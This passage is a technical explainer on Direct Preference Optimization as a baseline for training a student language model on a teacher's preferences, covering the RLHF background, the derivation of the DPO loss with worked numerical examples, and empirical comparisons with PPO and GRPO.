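# Direct Preference Optimization as a baseline for training a student model on a teacher's preferences

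## Teachers, students and preference data

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that had turned raw language models into usable assistants. These comparisons originally came from people, but they can also come from a stronger language model (the teacher), in which case DPO trains a smaller model (the student) on the teacher's preferences. Training one model on what another produces is called distillation. Researchers who propose new ways of distilling preferences now routinely compare their methods with DPO.

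### How a language model scores a response

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Write x for the prompt and y for a response with tokens y_1 to y_T. The probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

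π(y|x) = π(y_1 | x) × π(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × π(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_T−1)

The symbol π stands for the policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule for picking actions. Here the actions are tokens, and the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

Products like this get very small. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a total probability of about 4 in 10²⁰. Software therefore adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, their natural logs are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, and the log-probability of the response is their sum, −2.41. A model can compute this number in one pass over the finished text, without generating anything. It can therefore score text that a person or another model wrote, which DPO depends on.

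A response can have a high log-probability without being good. Longer responses almost always score lower, and so do unusual phrasings. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "pros and cons" and "cons and pros", which mean the same thing but differ in how often they appear in training text. Comparing how likely two models make the same response removes much of the effect of length and phrasing, and DPO uses this comparison.

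### Imitation and comparison

The simplest way to train on responses is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The trainer shows the model a prompt x with a response y and adjusts the model's weights θ to raise the response's log-probability, log π_θ(y|x). The loss is the negative of this log-probability, averaged over the dataset. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that trainers normally leave the prompt tokens out of the loss, because the aim is to train the model to answer well, not to predict what users will type.

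A preference pair can show that a response is bad, which SFT cannot do. It consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w (w for winning) and a rejected response y_l (l for losing). Pairs are also often easier to collect than good examples. Rafailov and colleagues point out that people can frequently tell which of two answers is better when they could not easily write an expert answer themselves. But a pair records only the order of the two responses, so the label is the same whether the chosen one is better by a small extra detail or the rejected one contains something harmful.

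Training on preferences can also drag a model a long way from where it started, so one needs a measure of how far it has moved. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes z, it is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_z P(z) log( P(z) / Q(z) )

The KL divergence D_KL(P ‖ Q) is zero when the distributions P and Q match and positive otherwise. Suppose P gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while Q gives each 0.5. Then D_KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.37 but D_KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.51, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, because the order matters. For language models the outcomes are all possible responses, which are too many to sum over, so in practice one samples responses from P and averages log P − log Q. If P is the model in training and Q is its starting point, the divergence becomes large when the trained model often writes things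 that the original would almost never have written.

### The three stages of RLHF

DPO has the same goal as RLHF, an older method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version of RLHF, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT with a team of 40 contractors.

They began with SFT: contractors wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these responses. Next, the contractors ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. The reward model is a separate network, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The last step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further prompts, which needed no human labels. The language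 model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the language model towards responses with high scores. The contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Turning rankings into a numerical reward takes an assumption about how preferences arise. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of someone preferring y to y′ is

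p(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / ( exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′)) ) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

Here ≻ means "is preferred to" and σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change it. The derivation of DPO relies on this property. The assumption fails when a group of judges mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can reproduce those majorities.

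Fitting the reward model, written r_φ with φ for its weights, means making the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) )

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 points lower.

The reinforcement learning stage then looks for the policy that maximizes

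E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β D_KL( π_θ(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) )

E is the average over prompts x from the dataset and responses y sampled from the current policy π_θ. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The positive coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π_ref. For example, a response might have a reward of 3 and be about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, a log-ratio of 10. Its reward after the penalty is 3 − 1 = 2 when β is 0.1, but 3 − 5 = −2 when β is 0.5, in which case training pushes its probability back down.

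Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves too far from that text can get high scores for nonsense. Second, without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Training this way is complex. Responses consist of discrete tokens, so the objective can't be differentiated directly, and the trainer has to keep sampling and scoring new responses while holding several large models in memory. DPO targets the same objective with a loss computed directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

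### What a teacher can pass on

Lambert notes that "distillation" in everyday use means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its older, narrower technical sense, it means training the student to match the teacher's probabilities. For preference training, it helps to distinguish whether the teacher provides its own responses, its token probabilities, or its judgements of other responses.

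Training a student on a teacher's responses is just SFT. Kim and Rush introduced the idea in 2016 as sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD).

Token probabilities carry much more information than the teacher's text alone. Where the teacher wrote "large", it may have given "large" a probability of 0.5, "big" 0.4 and "huge" 0.1, and the student can train on all three numbers. If q is the teacher's distribution over the next token and p the student's, the loss at each position is −Σ_k q(k) log p(k), where k runs over the vocabulary. With a fixed teacher, minimizing this loss is the same as minimizing D_KL(q ‖ p). In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. Both methods require access to the teacher's probabilities, and usually a student that splits text into the same tokens, since otherwise the two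 distributions can't be compared token by token.

A judgement carries much less information. The teacher reads two responses, which may come from any source, and picks the better one, which gives at most one bit for the whole pair. But the teacher answers in text, with a letter or a score, so anyone who can prompt it can collect its judgements. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *ZEPHYR*, assume only this kind of access to their teacher. This matters because many of the strongest models are proprietary and can be reached only through their outputs. The teacher and student can also use different tokenizers.

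A teacher's responses are available on the same terms as its judgements, but judgements are worth using mainly because they can show what the student should stop doing. Tunstall and colleagues also reported that SFT on teacher text made small models more accurate on tasks, but that the models still responded poorly to the prompts people naturally write.

The distinction between the two is not always clear. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a family of methods that take the teacher's response as chosen and the student's as rejected, without asking the teacher to compare them. The preference is then an assumption that the teacher writes better. In their experiments on code and mathematics, they could check this assumption by requiring every chosen response to be verifiably correct and every rejected one to be verifiably wrong. Open-ended questions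 usually have no such test, so the preference has to depend on someone's or some model's judgement.

### From Constitutional AI to Zephyr

Gu and colleagues call the set-up in which a strong model labels responses "Teacher-as-Annotator", and trace it back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). In that work, researchers at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's. They showed a feedback model a conversation, two possible responses and a written principle, drawn at random for each comparison from a set of 16, and asked in multiple-choice form which response fitted the principle better. They mixed the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Then, as in ordinary RLHF, they fitted a reward model (which they call a preference model) and ran reinforcement learning against it. Human raters preferred the result to models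 trained on human harmlessness labels.

Bai and colleagues described this as self-improvement, and it is distillation only in a loose sense because the feedback model was not a stronger outside system. Later work kept the practice of using a model as the annotator, and its low price helped it spread. Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more as of 2026, and one from a model at less than a cent. He also warns, rightly it seems, that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while a model's labels are consistent but share the same biases, so collecting more of them does not average the errors away.

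Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model released in 2023, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 scored responses from several other models, and the researchers turned the scores into preference pairs and trained Zephyr on them with DPO.

Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on the feedback model's probabilities for the two options, so a 60–40 preference counted differently from a 95–5 one. They reported much better results from this than from binary labels. The Zephyr recipe keeps only which response won and discards the strength of the preference. Much of the later work on preference distillation tries to restore that information.

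### DPO as a baseline

A baseline is an established method that researchers run under the same conditions as a new one to find out whether the new one adds anything. A student's improvement after elaborate training shows very little by itself, because a simpler method might have improved the student just as much.

DPO is a suitable baseline partly because it needs little compute and is familiar. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start by training on model-labelled pairs with DPO or one of its relatives, even though reinforcement learning tends to do slightly better in controlled comparisons. DPO also uses about as little of the teacher's information as a preference method can. If a method that uses the teacher's probabilities or degrees of preference cannot beat DPO, the extra information added little, at least in the form the method used it. Gu and colleagues accordingly list DPO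 next to SeqKD and token-level distillation in their results.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) presents a loss with a setting, α, that controls how much weight the teacher's preference probabilities receive. At α = 1 the loss is ordinary DPO, so lowering α shows what the probabilities add. Cai and colleagues instead use DPO throughout, hold the student, the prompts, the chosen responses and the training budget constant, and change only where the rejected responses come from.

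All of this assumes that DPO was run well, and "DPO" in a results table can refer to quite different training procedures. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) compares DPO with SFT on a teacher's correct solutions to mathematics problems. DPO did better for most students, but worse for those that initially gave the correct solutions the lowest probability. Running SFT before DPO fixed this. A new method could therefore clearly outperform DPO alone but show little improvement over SFT followed by DPO.

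Running DPO properly with a teacher comes down to six jobs:

1. Get labels, which means asking the teacher for judgements in a form that limits its biases and turning the answers into pairs.
2. Choose whose responses the teacher compares: the student's own, the teacher's, or those of other models.
3. Fix a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the student after SFT.
4. Train the student on the pairs, with a suitable β and learning rate.
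5. Check the logs and the student's actual responses, because the loss can fall while the responses get worse.
6. Compare the result with other methods, using the same student, teacher and prompts.

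## How the DPO loss follows from a reward function

DPO and RLHF share an objective, and the best policy for it has a known formula. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to eliminate the reward function, which left a loss that depends only on the preference pairs, the student and the reference model. The derivation relies on a few assumptions.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt x and any reward function r(x, y). Of all possible policies π, the best one maximizes the RLHF objective

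E[ r(x, y) ] − β D_KL( π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence is, like E, an average over responses sampled from π, so both terms fit inside one average:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

This step assumes that the reference model gives every possible response a probability above zero (full support). Otherwise the ratio could divide by zero. A language model normally does this, because its last layer gives every token some positive probability. But a response's probability can still be extremely small, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, warn that rewards computed from the ratio are then poorly calibrated.

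Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum but doesn't change which policy is best:

E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. It isn't quite one, because the values of the denominator don't add up to 1 over all the responses. They add up to

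Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

Z(x) is the partition function, a name borrowed from statistical physics. Dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The denominator is therefore Z(x) times π*(y|x). Taking log Z(x) out of the average leaves

D_KL( π(y|x) ‖ π*(y|x) ) − log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and β, but not on π. Changing the policy therefore affects only the divergence, which is smallest when π matches π*, so π* is the best policy.

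This conclusion holds only if π* is one of the policies available. Rafailov and colleagues assume a "general non-parametric policy class", which means the policy can assign any probability to any response. A real network has a fixed number of weights and may be unable to match π* on every prompt at once.

The formula was known from earlier work on reinforcement learning. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When β is large, the factors are all close to 1 and the policy stays near the reference model, while a small β puts almost all of the probability on the responses with the highest rewards.

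### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with the reference probabilities and rewards below.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.179 | 0.037 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.163 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.801 |

With β = 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(0), exp(1) and exp(2) gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. Dividing each product by their sum, Z ≈ 2.793, gives the fourth column.

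Response B has a positive reward, but its probability falls slightly, from 0.3 to 0.292. A response gains probability only if its reward is above β log Z(x), which is about 1.027 here, and B's reward is 1. Whether a response becomes more likely therefore depends on how its reward compares with those of the alternatives, not on whether the reward is positive.

This policy scores higher than the obvious alternatives. The reference model has an average reward of 0.7 and incurs no penalty, so it scores 0.7. A policy that always answers C gets a reward of 2, but its divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.609, so it scores only 0.391. The best policy has an average reward of 1.350 and a divergence of 0.323, so it scores 1.027, which equals β log Z(x), as the derivation implies.

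Halving β to 0.5 weakens the penalty. Z rises to about 13.636, C's probability to 0.801 and the average reward to 1.764, while the divergence nearly triples to 0.915. B's probability now falls to 0.163 because C's rises so much.

### From the policy back to the reward

RLHF has a reward function and needs the policy. Rafailov and colleagues asked what the reward function must have been if a given policy is the best one. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

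r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is easy to compute because it needs only the probability of one response under two models. In the example with β = 1, this term is −1.027 for A, −0.027 for B and 0.973 for C, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z ≈ 1.027. With β = 0.5, the term is −1.306, −0.306 and 0.694, so each value is 1.306 below the original reward. In both cases, neighbouring responses still differ by exactly 1.

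The second term, β log Z(x), is hard to compute because Z sums over every possible response. With three responses the sum is short, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens each. That is too many terms to add up, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation. For the same reason, one can't simply calculate π* from a reward model and use it directly.

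The problem disappears if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between the two rewards. Substituting the expression for r into that model gives

σ( β log( π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) + β log Z(x) − β log( π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) − β log Z(x) )

Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and the two terms cancel:

p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ( β log( π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

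In the example, the original rewards imply that a judge prefers C to B with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.731. The recovered rewards give the same probability, σ(0.973 + 0.027) = 0.731.

Z(x) would have stayed in the formula if the preference had depended on the ratio of the two rewards rather than their difference. Rafailov and colleagues show that Z(x) also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings of several responses.

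A group's preferences can be circular, which breaks the Bradley-Terry assumption, even when every judge is consistent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of three people whose individual rankings are consistent but whose pooled votes form a circle, with a two-thirds majority at each step. Labels from a single teacher avoid this problem, though a teacher can still be inconsistent.

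### The loss

The last formula gives the probability of a label in terms of the best policy π*, which nobody has. The final step puts the student π_θ in its place and looks for the weights θ that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the dataset gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

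The DPO loss is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of the reward. Fitting this implicit reward to the preference labels also trains the policy.

Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities. Suppose the student gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −35, while the reference model gives them −42 and −34. Relative to the reference model, the student's log-probability is 2 higher for the chosen response and 1 lower for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the value inside σ is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the loss is 0.554. The loss depends only on these changes from the reference model, so it doesn't matter that the student still gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the chosen one.

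If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average loss is lowest when the student's implied reward difference equals the true difference. In the example, the true difference between C and B is 1, so among many judgements about 73% favour C and 27% favour B. Averaged over these labels, the loss is 0.693 when the implied difference is 0, 0.582 when it is 1, and 0.86 when it is 3. Increasing the difference beyond 1 raises the average loss because the loss on the labels for B grows by more than the loss on the labels for C shrinks. However, preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, and then nothing in the pair itself limits how far apart the loss pushes the two responses.

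Zeng and colleagues also explain that π* was by definition the best policy for some reward function, and that the DPO loss no longer enforces this once π_θ replaces π*. In a small example they repeat from an earlier study, the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third response 0, and the only label prefers the first response to the second. A student that never produces the second response gets a loss of zero, even if it moves most of the probability to the third response, about which the data contain no information. The RLHF solution can't do this, because π* gives zero probability to anything the reference model never produces. The example is extreme because it breaks the full-support assumption, but with real models too, the loss doesn't directly constrain responses outside the pairs.

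Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, go further and argue that DPO matches RLHF only if π* itself finds every chosen response more likely than the rejected one. Their argument starts from another rearrangement of the formula for π*:

log( π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) ) = log( π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) + ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )/β

In the example with β = 1, C starts at log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 relative to A. The reward difference adds 2, so C ends up ahead. With β = 3 the reward difference adds only 0.667, and the best policy still prefers A, although C has the higher reward. This seems to be a property of the objective that DPO and RLHF share. When the reference model strongly favours bad responses and β is large, the best policy under that objective will favour them too. Yang and colleagues treat this as a failure of DPO's derivation, but the algebra above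 never uses the condition, and the equation holds whichever response π* prefers. Their warning is still useful, because a reader could easily assume that a low DPO loss means that the student prefers the chosen responses.

### What a training step does

Write r̂_θ(x, y) for β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ), the reward that the student implies for a response. The loss for one pair is −log σ(m), where the margin m is r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l). The slope of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so only the student's log-probabilities change with θ, and the gradient is

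∇_θ L_DPO = −β E[ σ( r̂_θ(x, y_l) − r̂_θ(x, y_w) ) × ( ∇_θ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ]

The difference on the right sets the direction of the update. Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down.

The σ factor gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is large when the student implies a higher reward for the rejected response, and small when the student ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. It is 0.88 at a margin of −2 and 0.12 at a margin of 2, so training concentrates on the pairs that the student gets wrong. The appendix of Rafailov and colleagues' paper swaps the two responses in this weight, which would concentrate training on the pairs that the student gets right. The version in their main text, used here, is correct.

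β scales the whole gradient, but it also affects how soon the weight shrinks. To reach a margin of 2, the student must change the log-probabilities of the two responses, relative to each other, by 20 when β is 0.1 but only by 4 when β is 0.5. A small β therefore lets the student move much further from the reference model before a pair stops mattering.

Before the first step, the student and the reference model are normally identical. Every ratio is then 1 and every implied reward is 0, so every pair has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693 and a weight of one half. If the first logged loss differs clearly from 0.693, the reference model is usually not the one the student started from.

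The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. On summarization, the resulting model produced nonsense, such as the word "when" repeated dozens of times. Unlikelihood training keeps pushing down the log-probability of a rejected response however low it already is, whereas the DPO weight falls towards zero as the margin grows.

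### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. These models are very small by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they are why DPO spread so quickly.

In the most controlled experiment, the models had to continue the openings of IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how well each method did. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and formed all six possible pairs from each set of four. In each pair, the continuation that the classifier rated more positive became the chosen one.

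A further experiment compared DPO with PPO and other methods in 22 training runs, varying how strongly each method held the model to the reference. Each run recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. The comparison needs both numbers because a method can gain reward by moving further from the reference. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that used the true reward instead of a learned one.

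The last result is odd because DPO and PPO have the same objective, and this version of PPO used the true reward. With ideal optimization, it should have done at least as well as DPO. PPO probably optimized poorly in these runs, although the researchers had tuned it and normalized its rewards. The experiment is good evidence that DPO is easier to get working, but it doesn't show that DPO has a better optimum.

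The second task was to summarize Reddit posts, using human preference labels from earlier research. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is). PPO's results fell sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's were more stable. On news articles, without further training, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

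In a direct comparison of the two models' summaries, 272 human respondents preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its prompt mentioned conciseness, but only 47% of the time when it didn't. The wording of the prompt changed which method won, so a small difference in win rate may depend on how the judge was prompted.

On the dialogue task, which used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, the researchers couldn't make a real comparison with PPO because they found no settings at which a publicly available PPO model did better than the untrained base model. Instead, they compared DPO with sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well, using a small fraction of the compute to generate each answer.

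### DPO against PPO since 2023

Later comparisons have been less favourable to DPO. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier test on the same conversations from Anthropic, in which GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's response 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, with ties in the other 28%. Raheja and Pochhi review a 2024 comparison in which switching from DPO to PPO improved results by up to 2.5%, while better preference data improved them by up to 8%.

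DPO still needs much less memory than classic RLHF. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts four models in memory for classic RLHF and two for DPO. PPO needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates how well a partly written response will turn out. DPO needs only the student and the reference model, and one can compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance.

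*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed theoretical explanation of why DPO and RLHF can produce different results despite having the same objective. It first assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent π*, the two methods do equally well. If only the reward model is too weak, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because RLHF loses information when it fits the reward. If only the policy is too weak, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, because it has a correct reward and can find the best policy the model can represent. If both are too weak, either method can do better.

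The case with a weak policy is especially relevant to distillation, where the student is usually small. Shi and colleagues tested it with a GPT-2 model of 774 million parameters and an existing reward model that they treated as the ground truth. When they froze the first half of the model's layers to limit the policy, RLHF did better than online DPO, which trains on newly sampled responses. When they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, DPO did better. Both results match the theory, though the models are small and the restrictions artificial.

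DPO and explicit reward modeling also differ when data is limited. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token based on how the rest of the response is likely to turn out, which is more complicated to learn. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward depends on only k out of d features. With n preference pairs, the reward model's error shrinks roughly like k log d / n and DPO's like d / n. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the explicit reward model ranked responses more accurately than the DPO-trained model as the data became scarcer.

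Shi and colleagues also suggest that DPO beat PPO in the 2023 film review experiment because PPO's reward model was weak. This can be only part of the explanation, because DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the true reward.

Another difference is that PPO trains on responses the model has just generated, while ordinary DPO is offline, meaning it uses pairs collected before training. PPO also computes its KL penalty on these new responses at every step. Raheja and Pochhi write that in DPO the KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training. They cite a theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods like DPO need data covering everything any policy might produce, whereas online methods need to cover only what the best policy would produce.

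Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, changing only how often they generated new responses for the pairs. They also trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a successor to PPO. GRPO compares each response with the average of a group of responses to the same prompt, so it needs no value model. They did separate training runs for mathematics, with rewards from an answer checker, and for general instructions, with rewards from a reward model. The table gives accuracy on the Math500 problems and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is how often a judge model (here GPT-4) prefers a response to a baseline's, corrected for length.

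| Training | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, generator updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Offline DPO was clearly the worst of the trained versions, but DPO with new responses did about as well as GRPO on mathematics and better on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, another instruction benchmark, whether DPO or GRPO ranked higher depended on which model judged. This suggests that most of DPO's disadvantage in such comparisons comes from old responses rather than the loss. It also means that two baselines labelled "DPO" can differ more in performance than DPO and reinforcement learning do.

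Training on fresh responses doesn't always help. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter model's average on Danish tasks by about 0.6, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting point. The paper attributes this to the use of an outside reward model for scoring. In online training the student keeps adapting to the reward model's biases, whereas offline training uses that model only once, to label a fixed set of responses. The effect is small and comes from one setting, but a teacher is also an outside judge, so the same thing could happen in distillation. Developers still use both versions. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes tuning experiments for offline DPO, online DPO and ways of combining them.

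The size of the gap also depends on the task. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models in about 240 runs with the same data, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. At 1.5 billion parameters, models trained with a variant of GRPO solved 58.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 54.4% for SFT on correct solutions and 49.1% for DPO. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead of the GRPO variant, and Li did not run GRPO on the larger models. On harder competition problems, the five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 percentage points of each other. Using the same settings for every method makes the comparison clean, but it can disadvantage methods that those settings suit badly.

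Li also trained models with 19 modified versions of the DPO loss, using five runs for each. None was significantly better than the original after correcting for the number of comparisons, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. But on a model with 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first, about 2 points ahead of DPO. A ranking of losses on one small student may therefore not hold for a larger one.

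## What it means to treat the student as a reward model

The full title of Rafailov and colleagues' paper ends with the words "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The reward they mean is the implicit reward, the quantity that appears twice in the DPO loss:

r̂_θ(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The implicit reward for a response is positive if the student gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, negative if the student gives it a lower one, and zero if the two probabilities are equal. With β = 0.1, each doubling of the student's probability for a response adds about 0.07 to the reward.

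### What the claim asserts

Every language model has an implicit reward relative to a reference model, whether or not it was trained with DPO. Multiplying π_ref(y|x) by exp(r̂_θ(x, y)/β), as in the formula for the best policy, gives back π_θ(y|x). These probabilities sum to 1 over all responses, so Z(x) is 1 and π_θ is the best policy for its own implicit reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states this as a lemma, which holds if the policy gives no probability to responses that the reference model never produces.

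This part of the claim is almost circular. If someone fine-tunes a model to write in capital letters, its implicit reward favours capital letters, and the model is optimal for that reward. The implicit reward measures quality, to the extent that it does, because DPO fits it to preference labels, not because of the algebra.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can represent any preferences that an explicit reward model can. This holds even though an implicit reward has to come from a probability distribution, while an explicit reward model can assign any scores.

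### Rewards that differ only by prompt

They call two reward functions r and r′ equivalent if

r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)

for some function f that depends only on the prompt. For example, adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from every response to another gives an equivalent reward function. This sorts all reward functions into classes, and two lemmas show that the members of a class are interchangeable.

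Equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities (Lemma 1), because f(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry model just as β log Z(x) did. They also have the same best policy (Lemma 2). Adding f(x) to the rewards multiplies every term π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) by exp(f(x)/β). Z(x), the sum of these terms, is multiplied by the same factor, so the factor cancels when each term is divided by Z(x).

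We therefore can't tell from preference labels which reward function in a class produced them, but every function in the class leads to the same best policy.

By Theorem 1, if β is positive and the reference model has full support, every equivalence class of rewards contains one of the form β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) for some policy π. The proof uses the fact that any reward r equals β log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) plus β log Z(x), where π_r is the best policy for r. The second term depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it from r leaves an equivalent reward of the required form.

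Each class has only one such member. Suppose a class had two, from policies π and π′, that differed by f(x). Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response y. Each policy's probabilities sum to 1 over all responses, so summing both sides over y gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β). Hence f(x) = 0, and the two rewards are the same.

In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 became −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 belong to the same class and give the same three values, because log Z also rises by 10. The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 fixes the offset. *Reward Bias Substitution* mentions a related method that uses a free network for the implicit reward. This network has no such requirement, so the trainer has to limit the offset explicitly.

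Theorem 1 guarantees only that a suitable policy exists, not that a small student can represent it or that training on a limited number of pairs will find it.

### Comparing scores within and across prompts

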